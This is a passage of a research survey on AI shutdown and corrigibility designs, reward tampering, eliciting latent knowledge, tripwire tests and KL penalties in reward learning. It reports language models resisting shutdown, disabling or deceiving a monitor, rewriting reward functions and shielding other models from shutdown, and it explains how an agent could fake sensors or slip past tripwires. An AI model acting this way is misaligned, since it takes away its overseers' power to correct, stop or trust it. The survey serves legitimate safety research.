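An agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it wins. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it could commit to doing something destructive whenever it loses, so that the programmers press the button. If the programmers would shut the agent down after a suspicious-looking success, it also has a reason to change how they react.

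Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about the button might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because compensating the agent for a bad shutdown is central to the correction. Their requirements also conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of $U_N$ until someone presses the button has no reason to prepare for a press, and nobody had specified how much the agent should give up to prepare for one.

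Some simple learning algorithms already behave as if nobody will interrupt them. Arbital describes a result by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong about two standard algorithms. A Q-learning agent values each situation by the best action it could take next, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. A Sarsa agent uses the rewards it actually received, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to the algorithm fixes this. The result assumes that the agents can't modify themselves, so it doesn't address the machinery problem.

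### Changing how the agent reasons about the press

Jessica Taylor's variant, causal indifference, has the agent plan for two imagined worlds. In one, something outside the agent's control presses the button, and in the other the button stays unpressed whatever the agent has done. The agent maximizes its $U_N$ score in the unpressed world plus its $U_S$ score in the pressed world. The arm is useless here because the coin is fair in the unpressed world too, and watching and building both score 5. Unstoppable machinery now lowers the agent's score in the pressed world, and no bonus makes up for the loss.

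Causal indifference gives the agent unrealistic beliefs about the button. If the programmers tend to press it during fires, an agent that imagines the press has no cause does not prepare for a shutdown during a fire. Arbital reports a suspicion that such agents might misbehave because they treat what is really happening as almost impossible. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds that the agent has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

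Holtman kept the compensating bonus but had the agent calculate it when the button is pressed, based on its situation at that moment. After tails, the agent can expect no reward from continuing, so the bonus is 0 and it gains nothing from the arm. In the car factory, this correction stopped the lobbying at every level of lobbying power tested. Holtman also placed the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could change it, and found that the agent usually protected it, including the part that applies after the button is pressed.

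This agent still invests as if the press will never come. In one simulation, it paused production to improve the petrol line just before the press and never used the improvement. It also would not give up even one car to protect the electric line, which it would need only after the press. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent maximizing the after-press reward could not reach a minimum score. With the penalty, the agent protected the electric line. When it built a second petrol factory, it chose one that would obey a stop signal, though without the penalty it had been indifferent.

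Holtman points out a gap in the penalty. The after-press reward counts only finished petrol cars, so the penalty does not apply to an unstoppable subagent that makes only petrol engines. Building one is another nearest unblocked strategy. The claim that this design meets all five requirements depends on Holtman's assumption that advanced agents will generally try to keep control of whatever they build.

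Holtman's agent will also give up its corrigibility if offered enough in return. When a visitor offered it extra petrol cars for removing the correction, it refused four and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function raised the number required to about 5,000. With a penalty that large, however, the agent might spend heavily on defences against unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and anyone who threatened to alter its reward function could extort cars from it even if the threat was not very credible.

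### Uncertainty about the goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed another approach, which uses no bonus. Their agent tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person values. If the person tells it to shut down, the agent treats this as evidence that its plan would serve that person badly, so it complies.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of an agent that ignores a person's instructions because its programmers made a mistake. In this game, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of games, a sign error in the agent's model makes the −50 look like +54. The faulty agent is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the person says. It therefore loses 50 points in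 5% of games. These losses average 2.5 points per game, which is more than the 2 points anyone can win in a single game.

Carey then tried several safeguards:

- **A shutdown button that the agent may choose to obey.** The faulty agent ignored it, and the average result stayed negative.
- **A hard-coded shutdown.** The agent had to obey whatever it believed, and the average result rose to 0.9. When Carey added a route round the button, the faulty agent took it and the result was negative again.
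- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agent shut down, but so did the working one, so the game was worth 0.
- **A compensating reward.** This worked if avoiding the button cost the agent slightly more than using it. It failed if avoidance brought a small gain, for instance because the agent could reuse the button's parts.

Uncertainty fails here because the agent interprets the shutdown command using the same model that contains the error. The agent would have to be uncertain about everything its designers might have got wrong, and they are unlikely to list all of it. Uncertainty helps when the agent's model is roughly right, but people most need a shutdown button when it isn't.

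Carey and Everitt later set out three conditions for a shutdown button to work, using the example of a chatbot that tries to keep its user talking. The chatbot must shut down whenever the user asks. The user must be vigilant, asking for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them. Shutting down must also not be harmful in itself, since the chatbot could otherwise make itself indispensable. They prove that when all three conditions hold, the user is on average no worse off than under a neutral baseline.

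Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximizes any objective subject to these conditions. But to check whether the user is vigilant, the algorithm needs the user's true utility function, and designers who had that could give it to the agent instead. They acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user. The conditions also allow some manipulation. For example, an agent that cured cancer could meet all three while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

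### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) showed that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximize expected utility. Under fairly weak conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. Agents that discriminate well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. More patient agents will give up more now to influence a later press, although patience is also part of what makes them useful.

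Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences as a solution. Utility indifference requires an exact balance, which the slightest extra benefit on one side upsets. A preferential gap does not have this weakness. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and a career in music will usually still be undecided if the law firm adds £10 to its offer. Thornley's agents have such gaps between any two futures of different lengths, and have preferences only between futures of the same length. They will try to do as much as possible in five steps, but they don't prefer running for five steps to running for two.

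*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small gridworlds. The reward was designed to make the agents choose at random among the available episode lengths. They learned to do this almost perfectly and collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose.

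Thorstad objects that this is a poor measure of usefulness. In one gridworld, an agent can collect a coin in two steps, or press a button that extends the game to five steps and collect more. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. The number of coins the neutral agent loses on average can therefore be arbitrarily large. But with only two possible game lengths, it still collects at least half as many coins on average as the best agent, because it plays the longer game half the time. With ten possible lengths, it is guaranteed only a tenth as many.

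Some of this loss is intended, since the designers want the agent to give up coins rather than delay its shutdown. The loss is harder to accept when a job needs more time. Hudson (2026) also argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent that compares only futures of the same length may not be fully corrigible, because when it plans for the longer futures, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

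### Separately ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) argues that a single reward can't meet all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues. It assumes that shutting down gives the agent a reward of 0, that the agent can rewrite its reward to more than twice any genuine one, and that it can reach catastrophic states with a positive reward. An agent that maximizes its total reward will resist shutdown whenever continuing yields more, and it will rewrite its reward if it can. This follows quite directly from the assumptions, so the design Nayebi proposes instead is more interesting.

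The agent gets five scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The score for irreversible effects adapts attainable utility preservation, a penalty for side effects that Turner and colleagues developed. The agent adds up the scores using weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$, spaced far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a safety failure. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step game is then corrigible. If designers can learn the scores only approximately, the probability of a failure in that game grows in proportion to the error.

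This agent gives up most of its autonomy, because its highest-priority score rewards proposing an action and waiting for a person to approve it. That may be fine for an agent that makes a few important decisions a day, but not for one that makes thousands. The weighted sum is also still a single number. The proofs assume its definition stays fixed, so they don't show what happens if the agent finds a way to overwrite it.

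Nayebi extends the result to games with many steps, but only for very impatient agents. Let $\gamma$ be the value the agent places on a point of reward one step from now, compared with a point today. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than

$$\frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $M$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible task score, multiplied by its own weight. One of the margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, whereas $M$ is always larger than $4\alpha_4$, because it includes $\alpha_4$ and three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which means that $\gamma$ must be less than one ninth. An agent like that would not give up 1 point today for 9 points at the next step. A design for long tasks would need a different proof.

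Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever break these rules. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's agent is completely impatient, with $\gamma = 0$, but its reward for each action is a prediction that looks far ahead. The method has two parts. The designers give the agent a way to refuse shutdown or any other change to its goal, at no cost. They then reward it for each action according to how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent did refuse, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

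$$R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a \text{ while refusing}) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts}].$$

Here $Q_G$ is the predicted total reward under the original goal $G$, and the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it doesn't.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a tile to reach its target. Crossing the tile may trigger a shutdown request, but the agent can first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 points, the detour reduces this by 1, the chance of a request is 50%, and $\delta$ is 0.1.

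| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

An agent that can refuse without losing anything gains nothing from the detour, so its original goal already ranks the detour below the direct route. The small bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. The arm in the coin example would gain this agent nothing, because the prediction assumes that the agent refuses the shutdown and continues with the tails result. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed agent does as well as the original until someone requests a change.

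Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92% of cases. The transformation leaves the original goal unchanged, so a model with a bad goal keeps pursuing it until someone intervenes.

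The proof holds only if every way the agent can block a request reduces its reward. Hudson's extension to subagents penalizes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents, but nobody has a complete list. Designers also have to give the agent a working way to refuse shutdown and then rely on training to keep the agent from using it, so if the training fails, they have made it easier for the agent to resist.

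### Shutdown tests on language models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

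According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. A user instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished lowered its rate to 67%. When the instruction added that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

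Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, looked for the cause of the resistance in an earlier version of this test. They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they clarified that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. Telling the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system had the same effect, although this should have made a model that was trying to survive resist more.

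This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but the theory never required one. An agent that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving like the paperclip maximizer on a small scale. Unlike the maximizer, these models took their goal from a prompt, so a better prompt could overrule it. A goal acquired in training might be harder to overrule, and the maths test provides no evidence about that.

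A model may also resist the shutdown of another model, as happened in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another. The compensating bonus would not prevent this, because it makes an agent indifferent only to whether its own button is pressed.

### Thorstad's case against the difficulty

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this supports the view that AI threatens human survival. That view would require agents to keep going when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe and people had asked them to stop. In the maths test nothing was at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after the models were given clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

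According to Thorstad, the theoretical argument also needs more premises. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, can conflict with staying on. A catastrophe would also be bad for many goals. To conclude that agents would resist shutdown despite this, one has to specify their goals and how much weight each has.

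Thorstad makes a similar point about Thornley's theorems, which describe an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to do anything. A request can change what an agent does. For example, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying the request and ignoring it.

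Carey's game is the best reply to this. The faulty agent received the request and ignored it because its model of what people wanted was wrong. Thorstad allows that an agent might make this mistake, or might not care about people at all, but wants an argument that this is likely. Soares and colleagues don't provide one, because they assume a flawed utility function and ask what follows. Thorstad's optimism also has a gap, because developers mostly want a shutdown button for cases in which training has gone wrong, and a dog that usually obeys is weak evidence about those cases.

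Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show that resistance to shutdown is likely. They assumed that training determines how an agent behaves only in situations it has already met, and that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally probable. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, most of those reward functions assign more reward to another option. Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. This seems right about current language models, which generalize far better than the assumption allows. But a model can generalize well without generalizing as its developers intended, and Grok 4 presumably understood the instruction it disobeyed in 72% of trials. Thorstad accepts a weaker worry, that models get little practice with shutdown requests in training,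 and supports giving them more.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that people who overestimate the danger will accept safeguards that make agents much less useful. This applies to agents that have no preference about how long they run, and even more to Nayebi's, which need approval for every action. It applies less to Hudson's transformation, which in theory doesn't reduce an agent's usefulness until someone asks for a change.

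## Extra sensors and tripwires for an agent that is rewarded by measurements

A shutdown button is useful only if people know something has gone wrong, and they often learn this from instruments such as cameras or software tests. Making an instrument's reading the agent's objective is a conceptual defect, because the designers care about what the instrument measures rather than the reading itself. The agent can then raise its score by doing its job or by changing the reading. Changing the process that measures or delivers the reward is called reward tampering, and the usual patches are more sensors and tripwires.

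### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what four idealized agents modelled on AIXI would do with a "delusion box". The box sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace any input from the world with whatever the agent likes.

One of the agents maximizes reward, which arrives as a number between 0 and 1 in each observation. Suppose it assigns probability $p$ to the existence of the box and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step without it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

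$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.5 points per step starts using the box by the time it is 67% confident, and one that expects 0.9 starts by the time it is 91% confident. Both may start sooner, because the calculation assumes the worst case for using the box and the best case for leaving it alone.

Another agent tries to reach a goal that it recognizes from its observations, and the goal's value halves with each step of delay. If the agent needs 3 steps to fake the right observations and 10 to reach the goal honestly, it uses the box when $p$ is above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable.

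The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns little from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best basis for general AI, but an agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to do the work its designers need. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs.

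An agent that fakes its reward may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can overwrite the agent's code. A reward maximizer with a delusion box can give itself full reward as long as it keeps running its original code. They argue that in a simple case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about keeping its code intact. It can still see the world accurately, because it needs to fake only the reward. Designers who notice the fake reward and try to correct the agent are then a threat to it.

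### Whether a trained agent would want the reward

These agents maximize their readings by definition. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal would end up doing the same. They treat reward as a message that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. Suppose a cleaning robot has received reward whenever the room was clean. Its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that clean rooms produce reward and the hypothesis that the signal reporting a clean room does. Sending more reward can't rule out the second hypothesis, because every reward fits it. The robot could test the two hypotheses by producing the signal in a dirty room, and it would receive the reward.

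The argument needs six assumptions about the agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that reward depends on the world rather than on the signal.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
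5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some way of intervening in the reward probably exists.
6. It can probably defeat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Michael Cohen concludes that an agent that meets these conditions and plans far ahead would cause everyone to die. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns deliberately optimistic probabilities to each way this might be avoided and still estimates the risk to be at least 39%. That figure depends on dozens of personal judgements, including how likely various governments are to pass suitable laws, so it adds little to the argument.

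The third assumption seems the most doubtful, and the best-known objection bears on it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner doubts that training will produce such agents, because the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it, and those may be about pizza. He later specified that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who argued that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do pursue reward.

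Cohen replies with the example of an agent that is repeatedly given new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out where reward comes from and then do whatever produces it. Once it found that this strategy works, it would at least consider using it elsewhere. Turner's side also cites people as a counterexample, since they mostly don't try to maximize their own dopamine. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they are born with many instincts.

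The video game example shows that a capable agent must be able to look for the source of a score, but a person learning a new game does this too, usually without wanting to edit the scoreboard. Language models have read a great deal about the difference between doing a job and falsifying the record, so they may well start with a similar bias against tampering. This bias isn't complete protection, since language models in experiments have occasionally rewritten their own reward functions, and rewarding them for doing so would presumably weaken it. Turner's objection is also no reason to worry less about an agent that explicitly compares plans by their predicted readings.

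### Judging the future by the present reward function

Many people expected rational machines to choose not to tamper with their own rewards. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed the proposals and concluded that reward tampering was still an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving agents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) made progress by distinguishing between changing the function that computes an agent's reward and changing the information that the function receives.

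The repair for the first kind of tampering is to judge every plan by the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007. Dewey's repair for the agent that wanted its button pressed is a later version. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that step. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and a repaired one maximizes the second:

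$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Future settings do not appear in the repaired agent's score, but they could still matter to it indirectly, by changing what it does later.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a user corrects the function, and standing on certain tiles also changes it. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function to reward both, then collects both. An agent repaired to stop tampering, but able to foresee how a new function would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, so the mistake remains. If the agent instead plans as if it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to avoid the user, and after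 the correction it gathers diamonds.

Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets them change it. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that pursues the reward function its user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This agent can prepare for corrections and has no reason to manipulate the corrections, but it might go too far in finding out what the user wants, for instance by forcefully interrogating them.

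The results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change the function to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world and not its own later settings. Even when these conditions hold, the designers have to write a good reward function.

The repair does not address false information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and the current reward function counts them as diamonds. Engineers could isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences would work indefinitely against more capable agents. They instead discuss a proposal by Hibbard to score the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its observations. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures can still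 correctly believe that it has no diamonds.

This requires an accurate model of the world. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without one would have simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The reward function must also read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is harder because nobody knows in advance where or how a trained neural network represents its belief about the diamonds.

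### What each extra sensor buys

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds its main example around this difficulty. An AI controls a building full of machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video gets a good rating.

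Christiano and colleagues note that this planner already has the repaired design, since it judges predicted futures by its current standard. It therefore has no reason to change how people rate videos. But some of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might lose the diamond while the camera still shows it. That plan gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe.

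More sensors would help, up to a point. Suppose that an honest plan has an 80% chance of producing a full set of good readings, and that the AI can falsify any one sensor with a 95% chance of success. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of falsifying all $k$ sensors is

$$0.95^k.$$

With four sensors this is 81%, so the dishonest plan is still slightly better. With five it is 77%, and the AI guards the diamond. A fifth sensor can change the AI's behaviour even though the AI could probably fool all five. The honest plan has an advantage because a real diamond satisfies every sensor at once, whereas to fake one the AI has to get each reading right.

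The number of sensors needed depends on how well the AI can falsify them and how well it can guard the vault. If its success rate at falsifying each sensor rises to 99%, the designers need 23 sensors. If it also gets better at guarding, so that the honest plan works 90% of the time, they need 11. If all the readings pass through one system that the AI can falsify in a single step, extra sensors make no difference. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is a very good sensor, but the AI might be able to incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

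No finite number of sensors makes it impossible to fake the diamond's presence. The AI's score depends only on the readings, so two futures with the same readings get the same score, even if the diamond is in only one of them. An extra sensor detects the missing diamond in some futures where the other readings look right, but not in all of them. (A sensor for AIXI's memory had a different weakness, since it gave AIXI more evidence without adding the missing hypothesis.) Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. Whether the sensors are good enough is an empirical question whose answer could change as the AI improves, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

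Designers can also leave some sensors out of the score and check them only afterwards. *some hacky elk ideas*, a forum post on the report, suggests that this works best when the withheld sensors record a different kind of data and fooling them takes different work from fooling the rest. The search then doesn't favor plans that do this extra work, because it doesn't raise their score. This stops being true once designers start rejecting plans based on the withheld sensors, since the remaining plans will be ones that look good on those sensors too.

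### Asking the predictor

The predictor must in some sense represent a theft to predict that the camera will still show a diamond afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on scenes they fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they don't.

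Two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal model of events into an answer. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the AI chooses plans by the human simulator's answers, it has a reason to fool people again.

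Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If people label 1,000 scenes and get 5 wrong, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while an honest reporter matches only 995.

In one proposed remedy, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the observers. The operator knows what happened and supplies the labels, so a reporter that imitates the observers gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. It would match all the labels and could still miss a trick that no person would understand.

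Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it gives a clearly false answer. Their counterexamples therefore show that a reporter could turn out to be a human simulator, not that it probably would. Learning to translate the predictor's knowledge may well be more natural for a network, and experiments can test this.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

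*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the problem that researchers can test on small language models. Each example has several measurements and a true answer. The training data includes a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which they are sometimes all positive although the true answer is no. A detector never sees the true answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

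| Dataset | Measurements | True question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on a simulated vault | Is the diamond there? | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor | Did the AI in the story make its profit? | Best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Did the original text meet a condition? | Best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
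| Function correctness | Results of software tests | Is the program correct? | Simple baselines did better than the new techniques |

The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the diamond results came to it. They say in their discussion of the results that none of the techniques came close, but their summary table lists four as close.

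The function dataset is closest to everyday practice. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Even the ceiling was low on this dataset, because the models often couldn't tell whether a program was correct.

The technique that did best on the stories used disagreement among the measurements. If two checks indicate that the diamond is there and a third indicates that it isn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize such cases, then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed. Extra sensors help here too, because failed attempts to fool all of them provide examples of tampering. A more capable agent would presumably fail less often and so leave fewer examples.

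These results don't show how well the detectors would work under optimization pressure, because Roger and colleagues built the fake successes into fixed datasets and did not train any model to tamper or to escape detection. Researchers have since tried probes on models that do exploit their tests, including in the 2026 work on steering a model's activations away from reward hacking, but they did not train those models to evade the probes either.

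Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either in solving the problem or in understanding why it is hard. Work continued well after that. The forum's list of posts on *eliciting latent knowledge* includes a 2024 paper presented by Leon Lang on language models trained with feedback from people who can see only part of what happened, and a 2025 post by David Matolcsi on obstacles in the Alignment Research Center's later research, particularly in estimating very low probabilities.

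### What a passed tripwire test is worth

A tripwire is in effect a sensor connected to an off-switch. Bostrom's secret tests can cover a system's abilities and internal content as well as its behaviour. If a planner knows about the tripwire and being switched off would lower its score, it looks for the best plan that doesn't set the tripwire off, as it would with any other sensor. That plan may be harmless, or it may do harm that the tripwire doesn't detect.

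Used as a test before deployment, a tripwire can be valuable. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems are bad, and that the test catches 90% of bad systems and never stops a good one. Then 10 bad systems and 900 good ones pass. The probability that a system that has passed is bad is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%,$$

down from 10%. If the test catches only 20% of bad systems, 80 of them pass and the probability is

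$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9} \approx 8.2\%,$$

so passing the test is hardly any evidence of safety.

The 1.1% figure applies if the developers measured the detection rate on systems like the one they are testing, and if nothing has since made bad systems better at passing. False alarms change it very little. If the test also stopped 10% of good systems, a system that passed would have about a 1.2% chance of being bad. But half of all alarms would then be false, which might tempt developers to ignore them.

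The 8.2% figure applies if selection or training has lowered the detection rate to 20%. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose developers respond to each alarm by adjusting the system and testing it again. If the adjustments never remove the underlying problem, and a bad system has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, the chance that the test has caught it every time after 15 rounds is

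$$0.9^{15} \approx 21\%.$$

The test is as good as it was at the start, but about 79% of bad systems now get through. Including the detector's output in the training reward could have the same effect much faster.

Developers avoid this problem if they discard every system that fails and build an unrelated one. If each new system has the same 10% chance of being bad, the first to pass still has a 1.1% chance of being bad, however many they have discarded. But a new system costs far more than an adjustment, and one built with the same data and methods may be related to those that failed. A cheaper precaution is to keep a second, different test that nobody has used to choose or adjust the system, and run it once at the end.

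## Limits on how far a model may move when its reward is learned

Because no instrument can measure whether a summary is clear or an answer is helpful, developers of language models train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The usual patch for the reward model's mistakes is to limit how far training may move the language model from its starting point.

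### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the basic procedure, applied to Reddit posts. People see two summaries of the same post and choose the better one. The reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write summaries that get high scores.

The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x,y)$. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

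$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means that people should choose the first response 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reward model's score is a flawed proxy even if the code has no bugs. People sometimes prefer a response that only looks good, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward it too. The reward model also learns from a limited sample of text, and training the language model changes the text that the reward model has to score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep raising its score as answers get longer. They had seen trained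 models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

### The penalty and what it charges for

The patch uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training, the divergence for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

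It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. Training then maximizes

$$E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* either fixed $\beta$ or adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty to every token (a word or part of a word). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes the penalty as typical of training with human feedback.

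The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

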